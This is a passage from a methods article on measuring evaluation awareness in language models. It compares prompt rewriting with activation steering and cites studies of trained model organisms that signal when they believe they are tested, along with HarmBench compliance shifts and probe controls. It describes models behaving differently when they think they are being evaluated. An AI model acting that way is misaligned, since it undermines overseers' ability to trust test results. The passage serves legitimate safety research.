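Both terms use the same text, so no rewriter can drop the line about the factory workers, add its own style or hide a honeypot, and the judge of behaviour compares responses to identical prompts. This would help with the missed-deadline item, which Xiong and colleagues' rewriter turned into a request for advice. Steering Llama 3.3 70B towards real use on the original item would leave the model playing the employee, so a fall in deception could not come from a change of speaker. Outsiders can't access the activations of GPT-4.1 or Claude, so the same test on those models would need their developers.

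Steering can still have off-target effects, but they arise inside the model, where reading the prompt won't reveal them.

### Models with a known trigger

Researchers can't reliably tell whether an ordinary model took a prompt for a test, so they have trained models whose behaviour shows it. Donnelly and colleagues describe one by Hua, Qin and colleagues, from *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*. It writes Python type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) during evaluations but not in deployment, and it treats any contact with a fictional evaluation company as an evaluation. Steering the model towards deployment made it write fewer type hints. This is a positive control for steering, because the researchers had trained the link between evaluation and type hints into the model themselves.

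*How to train your model organism* (2026) points out that a trained model may produce the behaviour whether or not the trigger is present, so researchers must also measure it on inputs without the trigger to check that the two are linked.

Donnelly and colleagues wanted a signal that isn't tied to coding. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that print the sign § whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most remarks about evaluation from Qwen's reasoning. They then compared adding a sentence to the system prompt with steering at six layers. The table shows how often the model printed the sign in response to harmful requests (HarmBench), real conversations (WildChat) and exam questions (MMLU).

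| Change | HarmBench | WildChat | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 14.8% | 99.7% |
| Prompt says this is an evaluation | 94.3% | 62.1% | 99.9% |
| Steering towards evaluation | 40.8% | 37.5% | 99.9% |
| Prompt says this is not an evaluation | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Steering towards deployment | 0.2% | 0.9% | 90.6% |

Wherever the rate had room to change, the sentence and the vector changed it in the same direction, but the sentence usually had a much larger effect. On MMLU, one sentence almost eliminated the sign, while steering barely reduced it. A researcher who had only the steering result might conclude that the sign on MMLU hardly depends on evaluation. Some of the difference may come from the model treating the sentence as an instruction about the sign, since a vector can't contain such an instruction.

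The direction that steered best was no better than chance as a detector. When read just before the model began to reason, it predicted the sign with a median AUROC of 0.485 across four datasets. This can happen when a feature varies little across prompts but the model responds strongly to changes in it. Suppose a model prints the sign when two cues add up to more than 10, and that across prompts the first varies between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 12. The first cue barely helps predict which prompts get the sign, but adding 10 to it produces the sign on every prompt.

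Results from models trained to have evaluation awareness may not apply to evaluation awareness that arises on its own. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that the way developers train such a model strongly affects how well interpretability methods work on it.

### Rewriting and steering in the same study

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* used both methods on ordinary open models. The models read 500 chat transcripts and judged whether each came from an evaluation. In the rewriting arm, a new system prompt told 35 models that they were being tested. The AUROC for distinguishing evaluation transcripts from the rest fell for 21 models and rose or stayed level for 14, with changes from −0.102 to +0.077. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it fell by 0.092.

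In the steering experiments, adding the contrast between evaluation and deployment at a single layer changed the AUROC by at most 0.017. Adding it at layers 4, 9 and 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lowered the AUROC from 0.676 to 0.552. The study concludes that steering must act on several layers to have a causal effect. That may be right, but the single-layer runs used three other models, and adding the contrast at three layers increases the total disturbance. A fair comparison would also steer Llama at a single layer, with the total disturbance held equal.

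The two arms agree fairly well on Llama, but a lower AUROC does not necessarily mean less awareness. Steering at a strength of +0.8 made Llama more likely to call both kinds of transcript evaluations. The share rose from 78.7% to 85.2% for actual evaluations and from 67.1% to 82.8% for real conversations. The vector is identical for every transcript, so it can't change how the probe's scores rank them at the first steered layer. The loss of discrimination must come from what later layers do with the shifted activations.

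At the same strength, a random vector of matched size left the AUROC at 0.685, which supports attributing the effect to the learned direction. With the sign reversed, apparently at −0.8, the learned vector lowered the AUROC to 0.601 and the random vector lowered it to 0.608. This drop could be general disruption, so the study's summary that random controls reproduced none of the effects is too strong.

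Steering towards evaluation and mentioning a grader in the text had opposite effects on compliance with harmful requests. Steering Llama towards evaluation raised the success rate of HarmBench attacks by 7.5 points, and steering it towards deployment made it safer, while a random vector lowered the rate by 2.5 points. Adding a sentence saying that a grader would assess the response lowered average compliance across 35 models from 18.0% to 13.2%. A sentence saying that the situation was real also lowered it, to 12.2%, so the cause is probably something the two sentences share, such as a hint that the answer matters. Steering was tested on only one model here, and Llama may be unusual, but this evidence doesn't justify treating the two methods as interchangeable.

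### Making a model talk about tests

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* steered four models while they answered 1,000 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark. A judge rated each response from 0 (no sign of evaluation awareness) to 3 (the model changes its answer because of that awareness). Without steering, at least 93.5% of responses scored 0.

Pushing towards evaluation raised the average rating by up to 1.5 points for Qwen3-8B, 0.7 for Olmo3-7B and 0.2 for Olmo3-32B. These are the largest increases from a search over layers and strengths. Qwen3-32B responded irregularly and returned nothing at some settings. Pushing towards deployment had little effect, but the ratings had little room to fall.

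Yet across six models, the correlation between probe scores and such remarks was below 0.19 at every layer, and in four of the six a random direction correlated with them at least as strongly. As with the sign §, steering worked even though prediction failed.

This is evidence that the direction can affect what a model writes, and weaker evidence that it makes the model believe it is being tested. The direction comes from prompts that contrast phrases such as talking to a real user and talking to an AI evaluator, so adding it may just make words about evaluators more likely. The study used random directions as controls for the probes but not for steering, so some of the rise could also come from disturbing the model at all. The study also didn't measure whether steering made the models more honest, which a user of the benchmark would want to know.

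### What else a vector changes

A direction can include a spurious feature as easily as a rewrite can. In the earlier example with headings, the probe's direction was v = (1, 3), where the 1 came from being a test and the 3 from having headings. A free-form real request sits at (0, 0). Adding v moves it to (1, 3), where a test with headings sits. If the model then writes more carefully, we can't tell whether it is responding to the test feature or the headings feature. Training the probe on crossed data fixes both the probe and the steering experiment.

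Two studies show signs of this problem. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* decomposed the activations of Gemma-3-1B-Instruct into features and compared them with the direction of its evaluation probe. No feature had a cosine similarity above 0.20 with the probe, and some features on the evaluation side corresponded to digits and capital letters. The paper describes this analysis as exploratory, and its steering experiments used a different model. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that steering GPT-OSS-20B along sycophancy features raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering along scheming features. An effect in the expected direction is therefore poor evidence that a vector represents the concept it is named after.

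#### Strength

Strong steering can push activations far outside the range that any prompt produces. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, a strength of 1 adds a vector roughly as long as an average activation. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, measured this excess in two tasks chosen because steering worked well on them. A Qwen model changed verbs from present to past tense, and a Llama model translated English into Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the median change in activations between prompts with scrambled examples and prompts with correct ones. Vectors of that median length had almost no effect.

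Shih and colleagues also replaced the activation at one layer with the activation from the correct prompt. This had less than 2% of the effect of replacing it at all the remaining layers. A null result from changing a single layer, like the one for evaluation awareness, may therefore mean only that changing one layer is not enough.

One experiment gives an example of a convincing edit. A model tracked a hidden state through a series of moves, writing the state down after each one. When researchers changed the state in the activations but left the written text alone, the model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another. Random edits of the same rank had this effect in about 2% of cases. A different move led to a correspondingly different result, so the model was using the new value. For evaluation awareness, the equivalent would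 be a vector whose effect depends sensibly on the prompt. If the vector makes the model believe it faces a safety test, the model might refuse a harmful request but would have no reason to refuse an arithmetic problem.

#### Random directions

Changing the model along a random direction of equal size shows how much of an effect comes from disturbing the model at all, which is often more than zero. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction lowered the rate of the studied outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 points at two high strengths. At the higher strength, the probe's direction lowered it by 33.9 points more than the random one.

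Vectors of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts, because the model is more sensitive in some directions than in others. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) therefore adjusted each vector's strength until it changed the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts by about the same amount. In Qwen3-14B, a direction meant to reduce sycophancy moved their measure of behaviour by 4.23. None of 320 random directions moved it as far, though one in twenty moved it by 2.35 or more.

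This is an easy test to pass, since random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular to the real one. For a harder test, Luo and colleagues rebuilt the direction from the same pairs of prompts after reversing a random selection of the differences, as Noël did for probes. Four of the 320 resulting directions beat the real one, enough to fail the threshold they had set in advance. But all four had a cosine similarity above 0.80 with the real direction, so the control included near-copies of the direction it was meant to exclude. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting these similarities with the result. A study of evaluation awareness could run both controls and also check performance on ordinary tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, three-layer steering lowered scores on grade-school maths by up to 3.0 points, a small enough drop to rule out a general collapse.

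### When steering and rewriting disagree

The two methods have mostly different faults, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than a larger sample from either. Suppose rewriting the factory prompt raises omissions from 10% to 30%, and steering the model towards real use on the original prompt also raises them to about 30%. The steering result can't be due to a missing line about the workers, because the prompt was unchanged, and the rewrite involved no vector whose disturbance could explain its result. The methods can still share a fault if the same format-sensitive probe supplied the vector and selected the rewrites, because both may then have changed how the model represents the headings. Agreement is most convincing when the direction comes from crossed data and played no part in choosing the rewrites.

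If steering raises omissions only to 12%, an off-target change in the rewrite is a plausible explanation. But the steering may also have been too weak, at the wrong layer or along a direction that the model doesn't use. The MMLU column for the model that prints § shows that steering can miss nearly all of an effect that a sentence could produce.

If steering changes behaviour but rewriting doesn't, the rewrites may still have looked like tests to the model, or the vector may have created a state that no real prompt would cause. Steering at natural strengths and comparing the vector with random directions helps to decide between these explanations. If the two methods have effects with opposite signs, as they did for harmful requests, at least one of them is not changing the property the researcher has in mind, unless they were applied to different models or prompts.

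Combining the methods gives a more direct test. The researcher runs the model on the rewrite x′ and adds back what the rewrite took away from the probe's score:

h″ = h′ + (s(x) − s(x′))v

Here h′ is a token's activations on the rewrite. Because v has length 1, making this change at every token gives the rewrite the original's score at that layer without changing its text. If omissions fall from 30% back to about 10%, the rewrite probably acted through the direction that the probe reads. If they stay near 30%, it probably acted through something else. But the change is only as large as those that occur naturally, so a null result may again mean only that changing one layer is not enough. The researcher should first try the procedure on pairs of prompts that differ only in a line announcing a test, to see whether it can undo an effect of that line on behaviour.
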